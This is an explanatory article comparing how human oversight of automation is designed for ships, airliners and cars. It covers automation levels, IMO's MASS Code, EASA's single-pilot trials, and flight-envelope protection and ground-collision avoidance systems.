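# Human oversight of autonomous aircraft and ships, and how its design differs from road vehicles

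## What it means for a person to oversee a self-steering vehicle

Human oversight of a self-steering vehicle means the arrangements that let a person direct it, watch what it does, and correct it or take over when it goes wrong. Ships and aircraft have had autopilots since the early twentieth century. Cars gained automatic lane-keeping and braking much later, and in some cities they now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Aviation, shipping and road transport differ in who has final authority, where that person sits, and how much time they have to act.

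Pilots, ships' officers and drivers all have to keep clear of other traffic. In the air, controllers on the ground do most of this, with a device called TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system) as a backup. TCAS queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon each could come dangerously close, and calls out a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb, when time runs short. On most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, and should begin within about five seconds. A ship's officer usually has many minutes. The radar tracks other ships and computes how close each will pass and when, and the officer then applies the international collision rules. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) divides this process into assessing the situation, deciding which rule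 applies, and acting. A driver may get a second or two, relies mostly on eyes and mirrors, and brakes or swerves. If the driver does nothing, many newer cars brake by themselves.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage separately and to a different extent, so a vehicle has no single level of automation, even for one task. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS handles the first three stages and leaves the flying to the pilot, although on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre too. A ship's radar handles acquisition and analysis, and the officer decides what to do. Automatic emergency braking in cars handles all four stages, but only in the last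 moment before a collision; for the rest of the drive the person may be doing everything.

Parasuraman and colleagues made this split as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work rather than only reducing it. A pilot who hears an automated instruction to climb has a different job from one who spots the other aircraft through the windscreen. The first pilot has a few seconds to follow an instruction that he has little means of checking.

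Regulators have taken up the same four stages. In 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for shipping, adopted the non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code defines a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Because of the "or", software that only analyses radar tracks performs a control action. IMO calls any human or software that performs or supervises a control action an agent. A ship's designer therefore has to state, for each function, which agent performs it, which agent supervises it, and whether each is aboard or ashore.

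### Who is in the loop, and who is steering

The "loop" is the cycle from information to action and back to new information. A person is **in the loop** when the machine cannot carry out a given control action until the person acts or approves. If a ship's computer proposes a turn to starboard and waits for the officer to accept it, the officer is in the loop. If the ship turns by itself while the officer watches and can stop it, the officer is **on the loop**. A person is **out of the loop** when the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop the action, as with most emergency braking, which is over before the driver could stop it. People in the field also use "out of the loop" for a supervisor who is formally on the loop but has lost track of what the vehicle is doing.

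Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to individual control actions, not to a whole vehicle. The same officer can be in the loop for collision avoidance and on the loop for holding a course. Being on the loop helps only if the person has enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act before harm occurs.

A second set of terms describes how person and machine divide the steering. Under **shared control**, both influence the same task at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system nudges the wheel while the driver is turning it. Under **traded control**, they take turns, as when a pilot engages the autopilot after take-off and disengages it before landing. A **takeover** occurs when control passes from the machine to the person, and either side can start it. Zhang and colleagues find both kinds of takeover among people who supervise ships from shore. A backup operator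 keeps evaluating the navigational situation and decides independently whether to step in, while a passive operator stands by until the system requests it. The two need quite different information from a display, because the passive operator knows almost nothing about the situation when the request comes.

To **override** is to take control of a function from the person or system that has it. The IMO uses the word more narrowly, for taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation. The wider sense is necessary in aviation because software can also override a pilot.

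**Supervisory control** means that a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine does the continuous steering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), the standard reference, reviewed how people operate the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth. Murky water and delays and noise on the communication link made direct remote control clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs alone. The practical compromise was a computer that could work alone for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person planned the work and intervened occasionally.

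A manipulator system that T. L. Brooks was building at the same MIT laboratory is a simple example. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator recorded commands to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If pulling met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, returned and turned again. The operator could take control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. But by then the stick and the arm were usually in different positions, so even this machine, which was in no danger of hitting anyone, needed a separate transition state to realign them before the person could steer.

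### Three scales that use the same numbers

Sheridan and Verplank's work also led people to grade automation by number. As Zhang and colleagues recount, the 1978 scale had ten levels, from fully manual work to full computer control. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected. A single scale doesn't show which of the four stages the machine performs, and it implies that more automation always means less human control.

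Each transport sector now has its own scale of automation. The scale for cars is J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. For ships, the International Maritime Organization's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of autonomy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts applications of artificial intelligence in aviation into three levels.

| Number | SAE J3016 (cars) | IMO degrees (ships) | EASA levels (AI in aviation) |
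|---|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | Who does the sustained driving, and who is the backup, while a feature is switched on | Where the people are, and whether the ship decides for itself | How a person and an AI application divide decisions and authority |
| **0** | The driver does all the driving; the car may warn or brake briefly | None | None |
| **1** | The system steers or controls speed; the driver does the rest | Seafarers aboard operate the ship with automated processes and decision support | The application assists a person |
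| **2** | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises constantly | People elsewhere control the ship; seafarers aboard can take control | Person and application work as a team |
| **3** | The system drives in set conditions; the driver may stop watching but must take over on request | People elsewhere control the ship; no seafarers are aboard | The application decides and acts, with human override in the lower half of the level and without it in the upper |
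| **4** | The system drives in set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself | None |
| **5** | The system drives wherever a person could | None | None |

Levels should not be translated between the columns, because 3 means something different in each. A level 3 car drives itself while a person inside stays ready to take over. A degree three ship may have no autonomy at all, since someone ashore can steer it by joystick the whole time, which the car scale would count as manual driving. At EASA's level 3, the machine makes the decision, and a person may or may not be able to reverse it.

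The lower levels of these scales do not match either. A car whose only automation is emergency braking is at level 0, even though the braking automates all four stages of control, because J3016 grades only sustained driving. IMO allows some operations on a degree one ship to run unsupervised at times, so the ship may temporarily get less human attention than a level 2 car should. An airliner's conventional automatic landing system can land the aircraft in fog, but EASA's scale does not cover it because it is not an AI application.

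Zhang and colleagues point out that even at degree four, the top of the scale, people still monitor the ship and support its control, usually from shore. IMO drew up its degrees to review which of its treaties would obstruct autonomous ships. They serve that purpose because a treaty that assumes a crew on the bridge causes problems at degree three, whoever or whatever is steering. They are a poor guide to what the supervisor of a particular ship has to do, and the function-by-function list in the later code is more useful for that.

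### The limits of the machine, and what happens beyond them

A level also doesn't specify what weather, traffic and faults the machine can handle. The maritime definitions are the clearest on this. An **operational envelope** is the set of conditions, capabilities and limits within which the whole vehicle is approved to operate. An **operational design domain** is the narrower set of conditions under which one automated system or function is designed to work. A **fallback state** is a predefined condition that the vehicle enters when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope.

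A coastal cargo ship might steer itself between two ports while a remote operator watches. Its envelope limits it to winds of up to 30 knots, no more than ten other ships within six nautical miles, and waters with a good data link to shore. One of its systems identifies small boats by camera, and that system's design domain requires two nautical miles of visibility. These figures are invented, but IMO suggests these kinds of limit.

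Suppose fog puts a ship's camera system outside its design domain, which the system should be able to detect for itself. The ship as a whole is still inside its envelope if radar and a lower speed are enough to keep it safe. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship can no longer operate within its envelope and goes into a fallback state, in which it slows, holds its position clear of the shipping lane and alerts the operator. If a current still carries it towards shallow water, the fallback state is no longer enough and a contingency plan begins, perhaps dropping anchor and calling a tug. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached any fallback state is in what IMO calls an unsafe state.

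The distinction between system and vehicle affects when the operator should be asked to take over. If every sensor that left its design domain triggered a takeover request, the operator would get many needless requests. If none did, the operator would first learn of trouble when the ship had no options left. Designers have to set the threshold somewhere between these extremes, and they have more freedom to do so with a ship than with other vehicles because a ship can often slow down and wait. A car can stop, though stopping in a fast lane is hazardous, and an aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land.

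### Bainbridge's ironies

The standard objection to all such schemes comes from Bainbridge (1983). *Ironies of Automation* argued that automating a process can worsen the problems with its human operator that it was meant to remove. Designers see people as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, chiefly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People cannot keep effective visual attention on something that hardly ever changes for more than about half an hour, nor can they check in real time the decisions of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than they do. Taking over is also difficult because manual skill and knowledge of how the system behaves fade without use. An operator who was not already controlling the process also lacks a picture of its present state; operators of manually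 run plants used to come in a quarter to half an hour early to build one up. Yet takeover tends to come when something is already wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because they give operators the least practice.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued from earlier studies and did not measure how quickly a pilot or driver can recover control. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For slower failures, well-drilled manual responses might give operators more time. The difficult cases are those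 where the process cannot be shut down, as with an aircraft in flight, and a person or machine has to stabilise it instead.

The main positions on oversight differ in where the people are and how much authority they have. In one, two trained people stay aboard and have final authority. In another, the machine can overrule the operator at the limits of safe operation, where a human mistake leaves no time for correction. A third puts command in a remote station, and a fourth puts one supervisor in charge of many vehicles, on the assumption that few will need help at once. Road vehicles have different arrangements, ranging from a driver who must watch constantly to a remote helper who advises a car that does all the driving. The sharpest disagreements are over whether a supervisor can take over in time, who is responsible for the outcome, and what proof of safety they must give first.

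## The case for two people aboard with final authority

Pilots' associations want two qualified, rested pilots on the flight deck of every airliner, assisted by automation. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), the European Cockpit Association and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents pilots in the United States and Canada, campaign together against smaller crews. They do not object to automation itself, since their members use it on every flight, but they argue that a second pilot does things no cockpit system yet does, such as noticing the first pilot's mistakes and landing the aircraft if the first pilot collapses.

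Seafarers' unions take a similar position through the International Transport Workers' Federation. They accept technology that supports the people on watch but oppose using it to justify cutting crews that are often already short of sleep. Both groups have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers and airlines do in saving money.

Aviation and maritime law both give someone aboard the final say on safety. The pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft, and a shipowner may not stop the master from making a decision that the master thinks safety requires. Cockpits and bridges differ considerably in how many people support that authority and what those people do.

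### Two pilots, two jobs

Airline pilots divide the work into two roles. The **pilot flying** controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The **pilot monitoring** talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists, and watches the instruments and the other pilot. The captain and first officer often swap roles between flights, but the captain stays in command.

This division makes cross-checking possible. Suppose a controller tells the crew to descend to 24,000 feet. The pilot monitoring repeats the instruction over the radio. The pilot flying enters the new altitude and reads the displayed value aloud, and the pilot monitoring compares it with what the controller said. If the pilot flying has entered 14,000 feet by mistake, the autopilot will follow that setting, but the pilot monitoring can catch the error.

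If the autopilot malfunctions, either pilot can disconnect it with a button on the control wheel or sidestick. A warning sounds and a pilot flies by hand, although software on some airliners still limits what the pilot can make the aircraft do. A pilot can take over quickly because one is already at the controls, awake and following the flight. One pilot can then fly while the other works out what has failed.

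### One officer, a lookout and an alarm

On a merchant ship, one qualified officer, the **officer of the watch**, is in charge of navigation for several hours at a time. The master may be asleep, and the officer must call for help when in doubt, for example when visibility drops. The second person on the bridge is a lookout, usually not a qualified officer, who watches and listens for other vessels and reports them.

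The international collision rules require a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. International watchkeeping standards allow the officer on watch to be the only lookout in daylight if the weather and traffic make this safe and help can reach the bridge immediately. After dark there should be a separate lookout. Shipping therefore already accepts a lone person on the bridge for part of the day. Even at night, the second person helps keep lookout but usually can't check the officer's navigational decisions as one pilot checks another's.

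The officer rarely steers by hand. A basic autopilot holds a compass heading, so wind and current can push the ship off its route. A track-keeping autopilot uses satellite positions to correct the heading and keep the ship on a line drawn on the electronic chart. Neither kind avoids other ships. In dense traffic or poor visibility, the crew must be able to return to manual steering at once.

When a ship is steering itself at night, an officer alone on the bridge can fall asleep with nothing to wake them. International rules therefore require most merchant ships to have a bridge navigational watch alarm system. Every 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the setting, a light comes on and the officer has to respond, usually by pressing a button. If the officer doesn't respond within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, it sounds where the master or a backup officer can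 hear it, and if they don't respond either, it alerts other crew members.

At the alarm's longest setting, about twelve and a half minutes can pass between an officer's last response and the first call to anyone else. A ship making 12 knots covers two and a half nautical miles in that time, which could put it ashore near a coast, though it hardly matters in mid-ocean. The alarm also tests very little, because an officer who has lost track of the ship's position can still press a button.

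The cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed near Kilchoan, on the west coast of Scotland, in the early hours of 18 February 2015. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the officer of the watch was alone on the bridge and had been drinking, and the watch alarm was not switched on. A lookout would have had a good chance of noticing the officer's condition, so the accident supports the case for a second person. But the rules already required a lookout at night and a working alarm, and the crew used neither. Requiring two people helps only if the crew is large and disciplined enough to put the second person on the bridge.

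### One pilot in the cruise

The most detailed test of the pilots' argument is a study that EASA commissioned after aircraft manufacturers approached it about flying with smaller crews. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the German Aerospace Centre (DLR) did the research, and their final reports came out in June 2025. The study looked at two ways of relaxing Europe's rules, which require two pilots on commercial flights by jets and by any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

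In **extended minimum-crew operations** (eMCO), two pilots are aboard, but during parts of the cruise one rests or sleeps while the other flies alone. In **single-pilot operations** (SiPO), one pilot flies from take-off to landing with no other pilot in the cockpit. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) records that the project consulted IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association as well as Airbus, Dassault and Embraer.

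The first concept is attractive on long-haul routes, where airlines now carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest in turn. If two pilots could take turns sleeping, an airline might not need the others. Pilots already spend some time alone at the controls. European guidance allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, and pilots also leave their seats to use the toilet. The concept would extend the time alone to between 120 and 150 minutes and make it a planned part of the flight.

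Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, judged one-pilot cruise by whether it was as safe as present operations with two pilots. They first described how a normal crew handles events ranging from a routine radio call to a fire, then asked what would change in each case if one pilot were resting. They drew on earlier literature, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

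#### The A350 trials

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes trials with nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot had to deal with a developing problem and decide when to call the captain back. The captains waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar rather than sleeping, and returned about two minutes after the call. To simulate grogginess after waking, the procedure barred them from taking any action or joining in decisions for 15 minutes.

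The first scenario was a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires on which a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover, and then had a heart attack. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until the heart attack, when a doctor aboard asked for an immediate landing. Three of those five chose a diversion airport before the captain returned. One picked Lisbon, overlooking that strong crosswinds had closed it. The crew found the mistake when they reviewed the decision together, and diverted to Faro instead. The mistake delayed them by only a few minutes, but it was the kind that cross-checking is meant to catch.

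In the second scenario, two of the aircraft's hydraulic systems failed. The lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.0 in the illness scenario. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme. The median fell only to 6.8 once the captain was back on duty, which suggests that much of the demand came from the failure itself. Several pilots said they coped because the A350's autopilot kept working and its checklists were clear. They expected the same failure to be much harder to handle in an older or less automated Airbus.

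In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot decided on a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew changed the airport after the captain resumed duty. These changes don't necessarily mean the lone pilot was wrong, since the nine crews chose four different airports after the hydraulic failure even with both pilots working together. Waiting could be risky too. One pilot continued towards Iceland until the captain could join in, which reduced the other options while the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible.

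The returning captain broke the 15-minute rule to some extent in five of the nine illness runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs, often by starting on the landing calculations. Pilots understandably called the rule artificial, since it required the person with final authority to sit and watch an emergency. A real captain just out of deep sleep might be even less willing to accept that they were unfit to help, because people judge their own grogginess poorly.

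Every run included a period with one pilot alone, so there was no ordinary two-pilot crew to compare with. The trials were designed to identify possible problems, and nine crews are too few to say how often those problems would occur.

#### The A320 trials

A second experiment used pilots who actually slept. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested **sleep inertia**, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. They had planned to test ten crews twice each in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who came once. They thought the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of the subject might have discouraged others.

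The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 6:30 the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. Three crews ended the rest period after 67 minutes, when they learned that the destination airport had closed, and had an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full two and a half hours of rest and had the same fire about 40 minutes afterwards, which gave the first officer time to recover.

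The recently woken crews were about as fast as the others on the urgent steps. On average, they pushed the fire button after 1.0 minute, against 0.9, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, against 1.0. They took longer to clear the fire warning, but that step was not time-critical, and one slow crew accounted for most of the gap. But one of the three woken first officers felt unfit to act, so his captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as best he could.

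This result is only partly encouraging for one-pilot cruise. The sleepers for whom there were data woke from light sleep, which should leave people less groggy than deep sleep does. Sleep inertia also affects speed less than accuracy, and the experiment was too small for an analysis of the crews' decisions. The literature the project reviewed suggests the effects of sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

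The captains who stayed awake may have been the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. They also reported boredom, and some avoided moving about or calling the cabin for fear of waking their colleague. The experiment did not allow coffee or snacks, which real pilots would use to stay alert, and it had no normal crew flying the same early-morning schedule for comparison, so it can't show how much of the tiredness came from being alone.

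### What the second pilot was doing

The study's main objections to one-pilot cruise concern things that a colleague does without special equipment, such as noticing that a pilot is ill. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to detect a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation. A replacement system would have to do about as well, and the researchers found no device that could recognise every form of incapacitation or impairment. Cameras can measure how often a pilot's eyelids close, but may fail in poor light or if the pilot wears sunglasses. An alarm like the one on a ship's bridge could require the pilot to respond from time to time, but it would have to avoid false alarms and interfering with other tasks.

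A flight attendant could look in on the pilot every 15 minutes or so. These checks would probably reveal a pilot who had collapsed, but up to 15 minutes late, and they might miss one who was confused. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Sudden and complete incapacitation is rare, but milder impairment does not seem to be. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) reports a survey in which pilots said they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the survey didn't define the term, the answers probably include plain exhaustion, and some cases may have gone unnoticed.

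The same report cites American accident data for 1980 to 1989. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in each one the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. These counts show how much depends on the second pilot once an incapacitation has happened. They can't be used to compare how often incapacitation occurred in the two kinds of operation, because they don't include the number of flights.

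Cross-checking is the other large gap. A computer can check some predictable entries, but Rutten and colleagues found no existing substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. A pilot flying alone has to check their own work, and a person who has misunderstood something is likely to misunderstand it again.

Some of the other hazards are ordinary. Healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, about as long as the planned solo period, and the pilot flying could not leave the seat. Others are rare but develop very quickly. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time. Today, on a long flight with extra crew, two other pilots would be awake at the controls.

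Medical specialists have made several of the same objections. Simons and Maher (2025), in a paper that ALPA hosts on its website, argue that current medical standards for pilots assume a second pilot in the cockpit, so removing one would require a new way of assessing medical risk. They add that sleep data from today's long flights with extra crew can't predict how a lone pilot would cope with monotony.

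### What the study proved

Rutten and colleagues concluded that it is not currently possible to show that one-pilot cruise is as safe as normal operations. The European Cockpit Association and its allies have good reason to welcome this conclusion, but it is weaker than a finding that one-pilot cruise is unsafe. That finding would require evidence of more accidents or worse ones, and airline accidents are so rare that a few days in a simulator with 14 crews could not have provided it.

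The finding also partly reflects missing information. Manufacturers said their future aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot and support the briefing when a crew comes back together, but they did not give the researchers the details, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. A regulator can reasonably refuse permission on that basis, because the two-pilot crew has a long safety record and whoever wants to replace it should supply the evidence.

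For the cockpits that airlines fly today, though, the researchers found that the available ways of detecting incapacitation are slower and less accurate than a colleague. Better data about the same equipment would not change this. The question remains open for cockpit designs that the researchers have not assessed.

The obstacles to full single-pilot flight are larger. There would be no second pilot to wake, and near the ground a collapsed pilot could cause a crash within seconds. According to the single-pilot report, which draws on literature and existing operations rather than new trials, the aircraft would have to detect the problem almost instantly, then choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. Rutten and colleagues observe that such an aircraft would be capable of nearly autonomous flight, leaving its pilot mainly to monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen situations. Bainbridge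 thought people did that job badly. Putting the second pilot on the ground would raise other problems, including the security of the radio link.

One person can manage the workload of some jets. EASA has certified small jets such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet for one pilot, and supporters of single-pilot flight can point to them. But small aircraft are held to a lower safety standard than airliners, partly because fewer people would die in a crash, so these certifications don't show that an airliner with one pilot would be safe enough to meet its own standard.

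### The argument for leaving a seat or a bridge empty

Manufacturers' argument about fatigue is better than the small-jet comparison. Two pilots aboard are not always alert enough to check each other. In the project's survey, pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other impairment, and many said that they had fallen asleep or seen a colleague do so. One-pilot cruise is partly meant to provide the rested crew that the pilots' associations ask for. If both pilots would otherwise arrive exhausted, planned sleep during the cruise could leave them in better condition for the landing, which is more demanding.

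The trials give this argument some support. In the two uninterrupted A320 runs, resting pilots slept for an average of 99 of the 130 minutes available. In the A350, returning captains rated their grasp of the situation at least as highly as the pilots who had stayed at the controls rated theirs, and most said that the aircraft's status displays made it easy to catch up. But only one of the two A320 first officers who had the full rest period was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards. According to the final report, the trials could not establish whether the concept would reduce fatigue overall.

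The benefit of the extra rest could disappear if airlines used it to schedule longer duty periods with two pilots. A flight planned to the limit might then have to land early if an emergency interrupted a pilot's sleep. Pilots in the A350 trials worried that the prospect of landing early would make a lone colleague slower to call for help.

The manufacturers' other argument is that the cockpit can change. Rutten and colleagues list the aims Airbus set out in 2022, which include managing pilot incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, and making the aircraft more resilient to failures. Some aircraft can already descend automatically after losing cabin pressure, and some small ones can land themselves if the pilot is unable to.

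EASA has taken up this route under the name "smart cockpit". It plans to look first at what such technology can do for the safety of two-pilot aircraft, and the two-pilot rule stays in place meanwhile. This order makes sense because a system meant to detect a drowsy pilot can be tested beside a colleague who would notice the same thing, which would make its failures much less dangerous. The pilots' associations have little reason to oppose that stage, since it would give a two-pilot crew better tools. The disagreement will return if the tools work well and airlines ask whether they still need both pilots awake.

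A similar proposal exists in shipping, where crews have more time to respond. In 2026 the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which sets technical standards for ships and certifies them, joined a study with the shipowner Polaris, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai and its autonomous-navigation company Avikus. The study considered letting the crew leave the bridge unattended, but only in low-risk open ocean. The officers would still be aboard, and people would be on the bridge in coastal waters and heavy traffic.

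The engine room is a good precedent for leaving the bridge unattended on quiet nights at sea. Ships used to keep engineers on watch around the clock, but many now leave the engine room unattended at night, with alarms that sound in an engineer's cabin. The open ocean is where a human lookout has least to do and is most likely to lose concentration. Officers who slept through quiet nights might be more alert for the harbour approach the next morning. A ship that detects something it can't handle may be able to slow down while someone comes to the bridge.

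Whether this is safe depends largely on how early the ship raises the alarm. Two ships approaching head-on at 14 knots each will close a gap of 12 nautical miles in about 26 minutes, but a person woken from deep sleep may need more than half an hour to think clearly. The system would have to detect large ships well beyond that distance, or slow the ship as soon as it raised the alarm. Small wooden or fibreglass boats are harder to detect because they can be difficult to see on radar and may carry no transponder. The collision rules require a lookout by sight and hearing at all times to catch such boats, so an unattended bridge would need cameras and microphones that detect them at least as reliably as a tired officer does.

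## The case for machines that overrule the operator

A pilot who has fainted can't use their legal authority, and a pilot with two seconds to act may not use it well. Airbus, the US Air Force and the makers of collision-avoidance equipment have therefore built systems that act before the pilot does or block the pilot's commands. The pilot stays in charge for almost the whole flight, and the system takes priority only close to a stall, a collision or some other limit where a mistake leaves no time for correction. Bainbridge also wanted automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds.

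These systems overrule people to different degrees. An Airbus airliner will not carry out certain commands. An F-16 fighter can take control from its pilot for a few seconds, but the pilot can take it back. The airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS usually does not fly the aircraft itself, but its instructions take precedence over the air traffic controller's.

### Limits that hold and limits that yield

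A wing produces lift by meeting the air at an angle, which pilots call the angle of attack. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the aircraft drops. Pulling up too hard at high speed can overload the structure instead. Engineers express this load in g, the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, so steady level flight is 1 g. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft stays controllable and intact. **Envelope protection** is flight-control software that resists or refuses pilot commands that would take the aircraft outside the envelope.

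Overruling the pilot is practical on fly-by-wire aircraft, where the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Airbus (2023) dates its full set of protections to the A320 of 1988. They apply in **normal law**, the rules the computers use when everything important is working.

Suppose an Airbus pilot sees a mountain ahead and pulls the sidestick all the way back. The stick commands a load rather than a position for the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. The maximum is 2.5 g, or 2 g with the flaps extended. The computers move the elevators until the sensors show that load, then hold it. As the aircraft climbs and slows, the wing needs a steeper angle to the airflow to produce the same lift. Just short of the stall, the computers stop the angle from increasing, however hard the pilot pulls, and the engines automatically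 go to full thrust.

Roll is limited in a similar way. If the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks to 67 degrees and stops there. The load in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, or about 2.6 g at 67 degrees, so a steeper level turn would exceed the load limit anyway.

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, distinguishes protection, which deters the pilot from crossing a limit, from limiting, which prevents it. The 777 uses protection. When the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, a motor pushes the control wheel back, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder than the motor. Boeing wanted the aircraft to feel like the earlier ones its pilots had trained on, and wanted pilots to be able to leave the normal flight envelope if they judged it necessary.

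Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reported an argument over the two designs between John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for ALPA. Rogers pointed out that the structure has a 50% safety margin, so an airliner designed for 2.5 g should survive about 3.8 g. He argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to use that margin, because the crash would do more damage than exceeding the design limit. He proposed a button on the sidestick that would allow an extra 0.5 g with each press, up to 3.5 g.

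Lauber replied that a fixed limit helps the pilot get more out of the aircraft. A pilot who is afraid of stalling has to approach the limit gradually and loses height while doing so, but an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and let the computers find the best angle. He also said there were no data on which to base training for the button, and that another half g might turn a near-stall into a stall.

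The physics partly supports Lauber. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft at 1.3 times its stalling speed, which is typical of a final approach, can reach only about 1.7 g before it stalls. It needs roughly 1.6 times the stalling speed to reach 2.5 g. Rogers's button would therefore do nothing on a slow approach to a hidden hill. It might help in a fast descent towards high ground or in pulling out of a dive. Lauber conceded there were probably circumstances the designers had not foreseen.

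Pilots on Rogers's side cited a China Airlines Boeing 747 that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled about 5 g during the recovery, which tore off large parts of the tail, but still landed in San Francisco. The incident shows that one Boeing airframe could survive 5 g, but not that a gentler pull would have failed. Lauber answered that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed, long before the dive began.

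There is good reason to think that airliners are safer with either hard or soft limits than with no envelope protection, but the accident record provides little evidence about which kind of limit is better. Airbus says that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. But that generation also has other improvements, and Airbus includes the 777 and 787, which have softer limits, among the protected aircraft. According to *SE202*, an entry in the online aviation-safety library SKYbrary, a US industry and government safety team found that excessive bank by a crew that had lost track of the aircraft's state played a role in 6 of 18 loss-of-control events. The remedy in *SE040*, another SKYbrary entry, is protection with either hard or soft limits.

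Airbus's limits are also not absolute. After certain combinations of failures, the computers switch to **alternate law**, which drops some protections, and after further failures to **direct law**, which has none. A crew used to protection may then be flying an aircraft that can stall, as the crew of Air France 447 was in 2009. Pilots can also force the change by switching off the right units. The 777 has a single switch for this, but Evans notes that Airbus aircraft do not.

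### Pulling up for an unconscious pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns, or lose their sense of which way is up, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an Air Force Research Laboratory article, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

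The system combines the aircraft's satellite position with a digital map of terrain heights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with the ground below and ahead. The system does nothing as long as the recovery would clear the terrain by a set margin. When that margin is about to disappear, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it throughout.

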